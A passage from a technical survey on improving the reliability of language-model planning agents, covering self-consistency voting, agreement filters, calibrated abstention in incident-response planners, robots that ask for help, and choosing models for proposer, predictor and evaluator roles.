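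Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the runs were right fell from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model is therefore the better choice overall, but when it is wrong, a second run is less likely to reveal the error. Althoubi also tried weighting each vote by the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

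A builder can't easily tell in advance which tasks voting will make worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most hard science questions, and that neither early agreement nor the model's token probabilities identified those questions. Mixing different models makes their errors less alike, but perhaps not by much. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a vote of three models gained about 1 point, but would have gained about 9 if their errors had been independent.

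### From short answers to plans

Voting became popular on tasks with short answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model work through each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on primary-school mathematics.

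Newer models gain less from repeated sampling on such tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, sampled Gemini 2.5 models up to 20 times and had another model pick out the most consistent answer. On questions about Wikipedia articles, this raised accuracy by 0.4 points and used about 20 times as many tokens. On competition mathematics, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples. Loo considers that poor value, but it removes four fifths of the errors, which could be worth 15 times the price on a live system.

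Wang, Wei and colleagues pointed out that their method needs answers from a fixed set. Plans rarely meet this condition, because several can be equally good. Suppose the web shop's proposer suggests "read the logs" 30% of the time, "delete temporary files" 30% and "reboot the server" 40%. The repair can start with either of the first two, so a single suggestion is useful 60% of the time. But those two split the useful votes, so a large vote always chooses the reboot.

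The same action can also be worded in different ways. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) had models write commands for Bash, the usual Linux command line. In 86% of cases, no command won a majority among five samples. Voting over ten samples raised success by only about two points on each of three tasks: Bash commands, a simulated shop and a household game. Choosing the sample the model gave the highest probability did somewhat better.

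*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) uses voting to choose each step of an agent that operates websites. A language model groups actions with the same meaning before the votes are counted.

| Samples per step | Success on copies of websites | Tokens per task | Success on real websites | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
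| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On the real websites, where tasks took about twice as many steps, voting lowered the agent's success rate, which fell further with every increase in samples. Lee and colleagues think that similar actions worded differently still split the vote. They ran each setting only once on these sites, so the exact figures are uncertain.

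Steps from different plans may also not fit together. These are two correct plans for the web shop:

- Plan A: read logs, roll back, delete files, restore database, start service, reconnect
- Plan B: delete files, restore database, read logs, roll back, start service, reconnect.

Plans A and B are both correct, but if a program joins the first two commands of plan A to the last four of plan B, the combined plan reads the logs and rolls back twice, never frees the disk or restores the database, and then fails to start the service.

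*Vote-Tree-Planner* (2025) avoids this by merging only plans that begin the same way. It arranges the sampled plans in a tree, counts how many pass through each branch and follows the branch with the most votes. At each step, it therefore compares only plans that share the same earlier steps, although equally good branches can still split the vote. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) builds a travel plan from separate parts, such as transport and hotels, joining them in a fixed order and checking the combinations against the traveller's constraints.

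Voting is often easier on narrower questions within the plan that have a small set of possible answers. In the web shop, these could be whether the disk is full, which backup is the latest sound one, or whether a given plan reaches the goal. The program can also compare plans by their predicted final state instead of their commands, so that plans A and B count as agreeing.

### 8,000 runs of a search agent

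*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of voting and filtering in agents. Mehta built ReAct-style agents on four models and ran each agent ten times on each of 200 questions, for 8,000 runs in all, at a temperature of 0.7. Each question came with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of them relevant. The agents had tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and submit the answer.

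The last column, derived from the others, shows how often a single run would have been right on the questions the filter left unanswered.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | Right when all three agree | Questions answered | One run, on the unanswered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 58% |
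| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 2 points. Even voting across ten runs added only 4.4 points for Llama and slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy. The filter, which accepts an answer only when the runs agree, added 6 to 14 points for three of the models but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

The last column shows that most of the answers the filter withheld would have been right. With Claude, the filter removed 27 points of right answers to avoid 11 points of wrong ones, so it helps only if a wrong answer does about 2.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. For Llama, whose disagreements were a better sign of error, the ratio is about 1.4. These ratios again assume that leaving a question unanswered does no harm. A stricter filter raises accuracy further but leaves more questions unanswered. When five runs of GPT-5 had to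 agree, it answered 48.1% of the questions and got 90.2% of those right.

Mehta attributes the weak effect of voting to early wrong actions, which send the rest of a run in the wrong direction. This explains why a single run doesn't recover, but a vote fails only if several runs go wrong in the same way. Part of the reason may be that newer models gain little from voting, since Loo also found little gain on questions from the same collection without an agent.

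Filtering by agreement misses errors that the agent repeats across runs. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent used at most two different action sequences in ten runs and its most common answer was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so repetition was less useful for detecting errors in Claude, the more accurate model. Mehta examined the answers to the hardest questions that were consistently marked wrong and found that about 30% were correct but in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

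Gemini's result is harder to explain. Mehta attributes it to a high rate of shared errors, but that rate, measured by counting action sequences, was 9%, the same as GPT-5's. Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer on 17% of all questions, compared with 7% or 8% for the other models, so it seems to have often reached the same wrong answer through different action sequences. Agreement among its actions predicted correctness much better than agreement among its answers did. Gemini was right on 86.5% of the questions where it used at most two action sequences, and on 41.2% of those where it used four or more. A builder should therefore test both kinds of agreement, although the comparison of actions used ten runs per question instead of three.

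At first, over 99% of Gemini's runs were identical, because the temperature setting had little effect until Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. An agreement filter would have let nearly all of those first runs through.

Agreement between runs was at least a better warning of failure than the models' own confidence ratings. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. Given a pair of questions, one failed and one successful, agreement identified the failure 65% to 74% of the time. The confidence rating identified it 48% to 55% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

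These results come from answering questions with tools that only read a fixed set of texts. Mehta notes that the analysis assumes such tools, because if one run changed a shared database, the change would affect the next run. Mehta also ran the models on 50 software repair tasks and found the same order from steadiest to most variable, but did not measure whether the filter improved the results. The filter's value for agents that change things is therefore still unproven.

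### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when each step is small and has one right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made a separate request for every move and voted on each.

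MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

An agreement filter with k runs has the same accuracy when it acts. MAKER reaches that accuracy without leaving any steps undecided, because it takes more votes when they differ. With p = 0.7 and k = 3, it picks the right answer 93% of the time and needs 6.4 votes on average.

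The rule is most effective when errors are already rare. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting, 35% with k = 2, and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with k = 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and it made every move correctly.

The method needs several conditions:

- On every step, the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one.
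- Somebody has to divide the task into steps and supply the strategy. Here the prompt explained how to choose each move.
- Every request must contain all the information that the step needs. MAKER passed on the full position of the disks.
- Errors must not recur on the same steps. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both.

To reduce shared errors, MAKER discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose from roughly one in 1,000 to one in ten once replies passed about 700 tokens. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

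The conditions about information and shared errors are easy to break. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that in a million-step task, the chance of losing information between steps must be about one in a million or less, however good the vote is. *LEAD* (2026) used the same rule with k = 3 on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap places. On some hard steps, the model kept returning to the same wrong move, and more votes did not help.

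MAKER carries out a known strategy, but a planning agent usually has to find one, a problem that Meyerson and colleagues leave mostly to future work. In the web shop, MAKER's method would suit a written repair procedure with one correct next command at each point, but not the choice of a first command, where two are equally good.

### Cost and delay

Three runs cost about three times as much as one. For Mehta's agents, this came to 3 to 15 cents per question. Lee and colleagues tested agents on far more demanding website tasks, where ten samples per step used nearly a million tokens per task. MAKER's cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps, because a longer task requires a larger voting lead at each step.

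Repeating a call increases delay less than cost, because the repeats can run at the same time, but the program has to wait for the slowest one. If one call in ten is slow, 27% of steps with three parallel calls will include a slow one. These waits add up over the plan when the program votes at every step, while comparing whole plans requires only one wait at the end.

If the runs go one after another, the program can often stop early. A vote of three can stop once two runs agree, because the third cannot change the result. A filter that requires all three to agree can stop at the first disagreement. If each run is right 95% of the time on a two-way question, the vote needs 2.1 runs on average and the filter 2.9. Running them in sequence saves money but takes longer than running them all at once.

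It also helps to use extra model calls only where they can change the decision. Lee and colleagues sampled several actions at each step and called the model again to choose among them only when the votes were split. This beat plain voting, and it also avoided making the extra call at every step, which sometimes overruled a correct majority. If the evaluator is good enough, it can instead choose among finished runs. *TRACE* (2026) trained a program to pick the best of several runs by a research agent, and on one test its picks were right 74.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for voting.

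For the web shop, a builder could use a single call for harmless steps such as reading the logs, and require several runs to agree before the agent restores a backup. The runs should agree on both the command and which backup to restore.

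## Stopping when the model's predictions disagree: two incident-response planners

An agreement filter compares the outputs of several runs. A planner can also compare the outcomes the model predicts for each candidate action, and ask for advice when those predictions differ. Two planners for recovering from cyberattacks show how this works in a complete design. The first, published by Hammar and colleagues in 2025, simulates the results of several actions and picks the one that seems to lead to the fastest recovery. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) added a rule for when not to act. Both planners write a plan for a security operator, who decides whether to carry it out.

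### Choosing the shortest simulated recovery

The 2025 planner describes an incident with six yes/no facts, much like the web shop's. The facts are whether the defenders have contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, closed the security hole and restored the service. Recovery is complete when all six are "yes".

One model both proposes actions and predicts their results. Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a fairly small open model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, on 68,000 examples of the task. Some examples train it to propose the next action, and others train it to predict the state that an action leads to. Before planning starts, the program takes server names and vulnerability numbers from the logs, looks them up in an online threat database, and adds the results to the prompt.

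The planner then repeats four steps:

1. The model proposes three actions.
2. For each action, the model predicts the next state, proposes a further action, predicts again, and continues until all six facts are "yes". It does this three times per action.
3. The program averages the lengths of the three simulated recoveries and picks the action with the shortest average.
4. It adds that action to the plan, and the model predicts the new state.

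The planner only counts steps, so it needs no separate evaluator, but its choices depend heavily on the predictor's accuracy. In the web shop example, when the update has been rolled back but the disk is still full, deleting temporary files leads to recovery in four steps, including the deletion. Rebooting the server changes nothing, so recovery takes five steps and the planner rejects it. Restoring the database also leads to recovery in five, because the command fails on a full disk. But if the predictor wrongly shows the database as restored, the simulated recovery takes only four steps, and the planner ranks this useless command equal to deleting the files.

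### A strict condition for filtering out hallucinations

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected number of steps to recovery unchanged. The action can be a real command that runs without an error, like rebooting the server. Taken literally, this definition leaves out actions that increase the expected number of steps. The 2026 version includes them because it covers any action that does not reduce the expected remaining time.

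The 2025 paper proves that the planner will pick a useful action if at least one candidate is useful, the program averages enough simulations, and

δ > 2η · J · (J̃ + 1).

Here δ is the smallest number of steps that a useful action saves, J is the longest expected recovery from any state, and J̃ is the model's estimate of J. The prediction error η is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next state. It is 0 for a perfect predictor and 2 for one that predicts only states that cannot occur. The condition uses the largest η for any state and action.

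The formula comes from a worst case. A wrong prediction can throw off the estimated recovery time by up to J steps, and each estimate relies on up to J̃ + 1 predictions, so it can be wrong by up to η · J · (J̃ + 1). The factor of 2 is there because these errors can make a useless action look better by that amount and a useful one look worse by the same amount.

If a useful action saves one step and recoveries take at most six, the condition becomes 1 > 2η · 6 · 7 = 84η, so η must stay below about 0.012. When each action has only one possible result, the model must predict the right state at least 99.4% of the time, in every state and for every action. If recoveries can take 13 steps, the limit on η falls to about 0.003.

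A later experiment suggests how hard this is. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, fine-tuned a model of the same size on similar data. It predicted all six facts correctly in 98% of 17,600 test examples. Even that accuracy corresponds to an average η of about 0.04, more than three times the limit, and the worst case must be higher. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the planner can still choose well when it fails, but a builder can't count on the guarantee.

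### Candidates that fail together

Choosing between candidates doesn't help if all of them are hallucinated. If each of N candidates is hallucinated independently with probability h, the chance that all of them are is hᴺ. With h = 20% and three candidates, that is 0.8%.

Hallucinations in the candidates are probably not independent, because some incidents are harder than others. Suppose that on one incident in five, each candidate has an 80% chance of being hallucinated, and on the rest a 5% chance. The average chance is still 20%, but all three candidates are now hallucinated in about 10% of cases instead of 0.8%. Nearly all of these cases come from the hard incidents, where a fourth or fifth candidate would add little. The same shared errors limit voting.

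The value of h is also uncertain. Hammar and colleagues estimated it from 30 sampled actions, and at the 99% confidence level they used, their formula adds a margin of 28 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 920 actions, and somebody has to check each one.

In their experiment, the hallucination rate stayed below the theoretical limit, but as they added candidates, it fell roughly linearly while the limit fell exponentially. They suggest that the condition on prediction error was not fully met, since three simulations per action give only a rough average. Candidates that fail together would also flatten the curve, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

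### Scoring the disagreement

The 2026 planner also asks for three candidates and predicts the remaining time T after each. It then calculates a consistency score:

λ = exp(−β · (1/N) · Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)²),

where T̄ is the average of the N predictions and β sets how quickly the score falls as they spread out. The team used β = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9. If the score is above the threshold, the planner picks the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains.

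For predictions of 5, 5 and 6, the average is 5.33 and the mean squared deviation is 0.222. The score is exp(−0.9 × 0.222) = 0.82, so the planner abstains.

| Predicted steps remaining | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 | Act |
| 5, 5, 6 | 0.82 | Abstain |
| 10, 12, 11 | 0.55 | Abstain |
| 5, 60, 120 | 0.00 | Abstain |

If the predictions are whole numbers, three candidates pass only when all three predictions are identical. The rule then works like a filter that requires unanimous agreement, except that it compares predicted times instead of actions.

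This rule treats the web shop's two correct first commands as agreeing because both lead to a six-step recovery, whereas a comparison of actions would treat them as disagreeing. But commands that restore different backups may also have the same predicted time, and if all three predictions are 5, they score 1 even if 5 is wrong.

The rule can also reject a good choice. If one candidate is useful and two are useless, accurate predictions might be 3, 4 and 4. The 2025 planner would use that difference to pick the useful action, while the 2026 planner would abstain. The third row of the table comes from an example by Hammar and colleagues in which the model predicts that isolating a database server, blocking the attacker's address and updating the firewall will all be effective. The example's score of 0.55 is still far below the threshold they chose for their experiments.

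### What happens after abstaining

When the predictions disagree and the planner abstains, it still uses the simulations to select an action, then asks for outside feedback on it. An expert can assess the action, or the planner can try it in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. The planner adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes three new candidate actions.

This repeats until the candidates pass the threshold. Hammar and colleagues suggest that a person can interrupt the loop if it has not ended within about 2 to 10 rounds. The whole plan ends when the model classifies the recovery as complete, and the consistency score does not cover that classification.

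They also prove a limit on how much the planner loses while it learns from feedback. Over K rounds, the total shortfall compared with always testing the best action is at most

C · √(A · K · ln K),

where A is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. The total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks. The proof assumes that feedback is accurate on average and that the model chooses each action exactly as often as the evidence so far makes it likely to be the best. Real models may not meet the second assumption. In the experiment, the shortfall levelled off after about eight rounds, which is encouraging but also means that somebody may have to supply eight pieces of feedback for one step.

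### Calibrating the threshold

A threshold of 0.9 means little by itself because every score depends on β, so the team set the threshold using examples. They prompted the model with details of incidents, checked its actions by hand, and collected 100 sets of candidate actions in which the one the planner would have chosen was hallucinated.

To limit the chance of acting in such a case to 5%, the method sets the threshold at the 96th lowest of the 100 scores. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of acting is 5/101, just under 5%.

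Given the resulting threshold, at most four of the 100 hallucinated cases can have scored above 0.9, so identical wrong predictions were rare in this sample. If five or more had scored 1, the threshold would have been 1 and the planner would never have acted.

The 5% is an average over possible samples. With only 100 cases, about one calibration in 20 would produce a planner that acts on more than 9% of hallucinated cases. The cases also have to be independent, which would be doubtful if many came from the same few incidents.

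### What the 5% covers

Hammar and colleagues describe the result as a 5% limit on the hallucination probability. More precisely, if the planner's chosen action is hallucinated, the chance that the planner executes it is at most 5%. The result doesn't limit the share of executed actions that are hallucinated, which also depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the planner accepts useful actions.

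| Chosen actions that are hallucinated | Useful actions the planner accepts | Executed actions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |

In every row, the planner acts on exactly 5% of the hallucinated choices. In the last row, it accepts useful actions no more often than hallucinated ones, so the score provides no information and half of the executed actions are useless.

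The limit also applies to one decision at a time. After abstaining, the planner gets new candidates and could accept a hallucinated one. If ten rounds in a row produced hallucinated choices, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the planner would have about a 40% chance of accepting one. Strictly, the guarantee doesn't cover the later rounds unless the calibration cases included similar feedback in their prompts, because the feedback changes what the model proposes.

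### Recalibrating when the temperature changes

Lowering the temperature can make the threshold worthless because it makes the three candidates more alike. Their predicted times then become more alike too, so the score rises whether or not the actions are useful. This conclusion follows from how the score works rather than from an experiment.

In the earlier full-disk example, all three candidates would be the same wrong command, "restore the database", 19% of the time at T = 1 and 79% at T = 0.2. If the predictor gives the same answer each time, all of these cases score 1 and the planner acts. A threshold calibrated at the higher temperature would therefore let through many more errors at the lower one.

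Recalibrating would restore the guarantee, but the agent might then always abstain, because too many hallucinated cases would have perfect scores. The 2025 planner used a temperature of 0.6. A builder who uses this kind of score should keep enough randomness for the candidates to differ, and recalibrate after any change to the temperature, model, prompt or number of candidates.

### Results on 25 incidents

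The team tested both planners on logs from 25 incidents, including ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, in four public datasets and counted the actions needed to recover. The 2025 evaluation counted an action with unnecessary steps as two actions. The 2026 evaluation probably did the same, since it has the same figure for the best rival model.

| System | Average actions to recover |
|---|---|
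| 2026 planner | 12.02 |
| 2025 planner | 13.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best rival model | 16.21 |
| 2025 planner without simulated recoveries | 20.87 |
| 2025 planner without fine-tuning | 25.68 |

The 2026 planner needed 26% fewer actions than Gemini. The 2025 planner's lead was smaller and less consistent. On one of the four datasets, OpenAI's o3 matched it (12.71 actions against 12.78), and the planner failed to recover the system about as often as Gemini did (3.0% against 3.3%).

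Abstention reduced the hallucination probability from 0.06 to 0.02, a useful improvement but smaller than the calibration might suggest. If the planner had stopped 95% of the hallucinated actions and replaced them all with useful ones, the probability would have fallen to 0.003. Some errors may have got through in later rounds of feedback, or the test incidents may have differed from the calibration cases.

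The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary because its choice was already good. The unnecessary requests matter little if a digital twin can answer them in seconds, but they matter more if an expert has to be woken at night.

### An uneven comparison

The published set-up describes fine-tuning and feedback only for the team's own planner. The rival models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were much larger but had neither. Both papers also report the same figure of 16.21, which suggests that the second reused results from before the feedback loop existed. Each request for feedback gave the 2026 planner an explanation of why an action would or would not work, which is valuable information about the answer.

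The table suggests that the planning loop matters more than the choice of the small model. Without simulated recoveries, the fine-tuned model did worse than Gemini. Nobody ran Gemini inside the same loop, where it might have done better than either planner. Gemini 2.5 and o3, which the small model was compared with, also generated most of its training examples, starting from 500 that the team had made by hand.

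The results show that a small model with fine-tuning, simulations and feedback can outperform larger models working alone. This matters to an organization that wants to keep its security logs on its own computers. But the results don't establish that a small model is the better choice for somebody who can use a large one in the same way. The large models tested also date from 2025.

### Comparing predictions with new alerts

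A consistency score cannot reveal an error that all the predictions share, but comparing the predictions with what actually happens can. The planner by Gao and colleagues predicts both the next state and the security alerts that will follow each action. After an action, it compares the predicted alerts with the actual ones. If they differ significantly, GPT-5.2 proposes a different explanation of the attack, and the planner starts again from that explanation.

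This planner recovered up to 23% faster than the same three rival models, with a similar failure rate. GPT-5.2 judged whether each action was effective, so the result depends partly on one model's judgments. Removing the comparison with actual alerts made only a modest difference. Gao and colleagues suspect that the test plans, typically five actions long, were too short for the comparison to matter much.

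Two weaknesses would matter on a live system. Planning five actions took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, while Hammar and colleagues point out that ransomware can spread during a delay of a few minutes. The predictor's prompt also allows a fact to change from "no" to "yes" but never back, so the simulated recoveries cannot show an action undoing earlier progress.

### Robots that ask for help

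The calibration method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses solved examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to planning with language models. Its system, KnowNo, determines whether a robot should act or ask a person for help.

Suppose a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The model writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the program keeps those above a calibrated threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

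To set the threshold, the team labelled the right option in 400 examples and checked the probability the model gave it. For a target of 85%, they set the threshold low enough to keep the right option in about 85% of cases. A model that is often confidently wrong gets a lower threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. On kitchen tasks, replacing Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the share of tasks that needed help from 67% to 86%, while the planning success rate stayed at the target.

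KnowNo's target covers all tasks, including those where a person helps, so it allows many errors when the robot acts alone. If a robot with an 85% target acts alone on a third of its tasks, and all the permitted failures occur there, 45% of its unaided actions could be wrong. The target also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

### From single steps to whole plans

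Limiting the chance of error at each step gives only a weak limit for the whole plan. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) starts from the Bonferroni correction, which adds up the limits for the steps. The sum is valid however the errors are related, but too cautious when they tend to occur together. For a 12-step plan with a 5% limit per step, the sum allows a 60% chance of at least one error. Bringing the total down to 5% requires a limit of 0.42% per step, and a calibration like the 2026 planner's would need at least 239 hallucinated cases to meet it. With 100 cases, the planner would always abstain.

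Ren and colleagues avoided this by calibrating on whole plans. For each example plan, they recorded the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. They used these values to set a threshold that gives the chosen probability that the set includes the right action at every step. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food, with a target of 75%. The robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so it met the target mostly through a person's help.

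In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) later tried to reduce these requests by fine-tuning a very small model to leave fewer options above the threshold. On simple tasks in a simulated grid, with a 95% target, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and their method cut it to 9.7%. The robot completed half of its missions without any help using their method, compared with 41% using ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, so a builder could try that first.

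It also helps to know why the model is uncertain. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates whether the instruction is unclear, whether the task is unfamiliar, and whether the plan is likely to fail. A planner should ask the user about an unclear instruction and test a plan that may fail, but a single consistency score doesn't distinguish these cases.

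All these guarantees assume that future tasks resemble the calibration examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes this limit for KnowNo. The limit is a particular problem in security, because attackers change their methods, sometimes in response to the defence.

### Limiting the errors among executed actions

A builder usually wants to know what share of the actions the agent carries out will be wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026) calibrate for this share directly in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their method works with any uncertainty score, so it could use the consistency score from the 2026 planner. They tested it with seven language models on question answering, not on plans.

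The calibration examples must include right and wrong answers in their usual proportions, instead of only hallucinated ones. For each of several thresholds, the program counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate. It picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that it cannot meet the target. The guarantee holds only if the model and its sampling settings stay the same, which is another reason to recalibrate after changing the temperature.

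Suppose the web shop's builder compares ten thresholds and wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of executed actions are hallucinated. Even if the agent makes no errors, a threshold needs at least 104 accepted actions to qualify. These should come from 104 different incidents on a copy of the shop, because actions in the same plan depend on one another.

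## Choosing the model

The thresholds, temperatures and votes described so far are tuned to a particular model, but a builder can also replace that model. Which replacement is better depends on whether the model's job is to make proposals, predictions or verdicts, because errors in each do different kinds of damage. The scores that developers publish rarely measure any of these errors directly.

### What each job needs

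The proposer needs range, so the figure to compare is how often its short list of suggestions contains at least one useful action.

The predictor needs to be accurate about the facts that an action changes. It should also give consistent answers when the same state is worded differently.

For the evaluator, false acceptance usually matters most. In the earlier example, where one proposed plan in ten was valid, only a third of the accepted plans were valid. A stricter model that accepts 70% of valid plans and 2% of invalid ones would raise that share to 80%, even though it rejects more valid plans. The evaluator should be tested on plans from the proposer that the agent will use.

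Using different models for different jobs can also save money. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives prices for two OpenAI models released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. A search of 50 rounds, with seven calls per round as in the web shop, makes 50 calls to the proposer and 150 each to the predictor and evaluator. If all calls are equally long, using Astra as the proposer and Sol for the other two jobs costs 36% as much as using Astra for all three. Using Astra only as the evaluator costs 57% as much.

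A small model with extra training can also be enough for a narrow task, as the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter incident planner suggests.

### Three figures to compare

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, and the hallucination rate is the share on which it states something false. These need not add up to 100%, because a model can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% of a set of short factual questions right and hallucinated on 49%. It presumably declined the other 5%. A model that got 46% right and declined the rest would be just as accurate but much safer in a planner, which can respond to "unknown" by running a check.

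The third figure is stability. In this invented example, two models each make 1,000 predictions, and the builder repeats every question five times. For simplicity, right answers never change between repeats.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 920 |
| Wrong, and different when repeated | 150 | 20 |
| Wrong, and the same every time | 50 | 60 |
| Share of errors that repetition cannot reveal | 25% | 75% |

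The newer model makes 80 errors instead of 200, so it is clearly better when the agent queries the model once. With an agreement filter, the agent acts on 850 of the older model's predictions, of which 5.9% are wrong, and on 980 of the newer model's, of which 6.1% are wrong. The newer model is probably still the better choice, because it adds 120 right answers for ten more wrong ones. But the filter removes three quarters of the older model's errors and only a quarter of the newer one's, so a builder who upgrades the model and keeps using five runs gets much less benefit from the extra runs.

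Real models can differ this much. In Mehta's runs, repeated errors made up a much larger share of Claude's errors than of Llama's, and Llama was the less accurate model. Published scores seldom include this share, so measuring it requires repeated runs like those in Yagubyan's comparison of six models.

### How well the strongest models plan unaided

Until recently, language models were poor planners without help. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested models from 2024 on problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for describing the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a valid plan in 16.87% of 160 cases.

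That result is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but no tools. A separate program checked every plan. The study compared the models with classical planners, which are conventional search programs that read the same files. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per task.

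| Tasks solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Scorpion Maidu (classical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 45 | 38 | 30 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 38 | 33 | 23 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 21 | 19 | 29 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 27 | 45 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| Rovers | 16 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| All eight domains (360) | 245 | 205 | 157 | 234 |

Gemini's total is remarkable because Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks, but a lead of 11 tasks could easily be due to chance. The tasks were also far larger than those in earlier tests. Some involved hundreds of blocks, and GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the same tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

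The models' results varied widely between domains. The models did best where the same few actions repeat, as in Spanner and Childsnack. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as the classical planner. An overall score is therefore a weak guide to how a model will do in a domain outside the test.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini went from solving 245 tasks to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. These drops are a reason to give an agent's commands plain names. "Restore the database" should work better than an internal code, especially with a weaker model.

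Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the domains even with scrambled names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never recognized, which means memory cannot explain most of its success.

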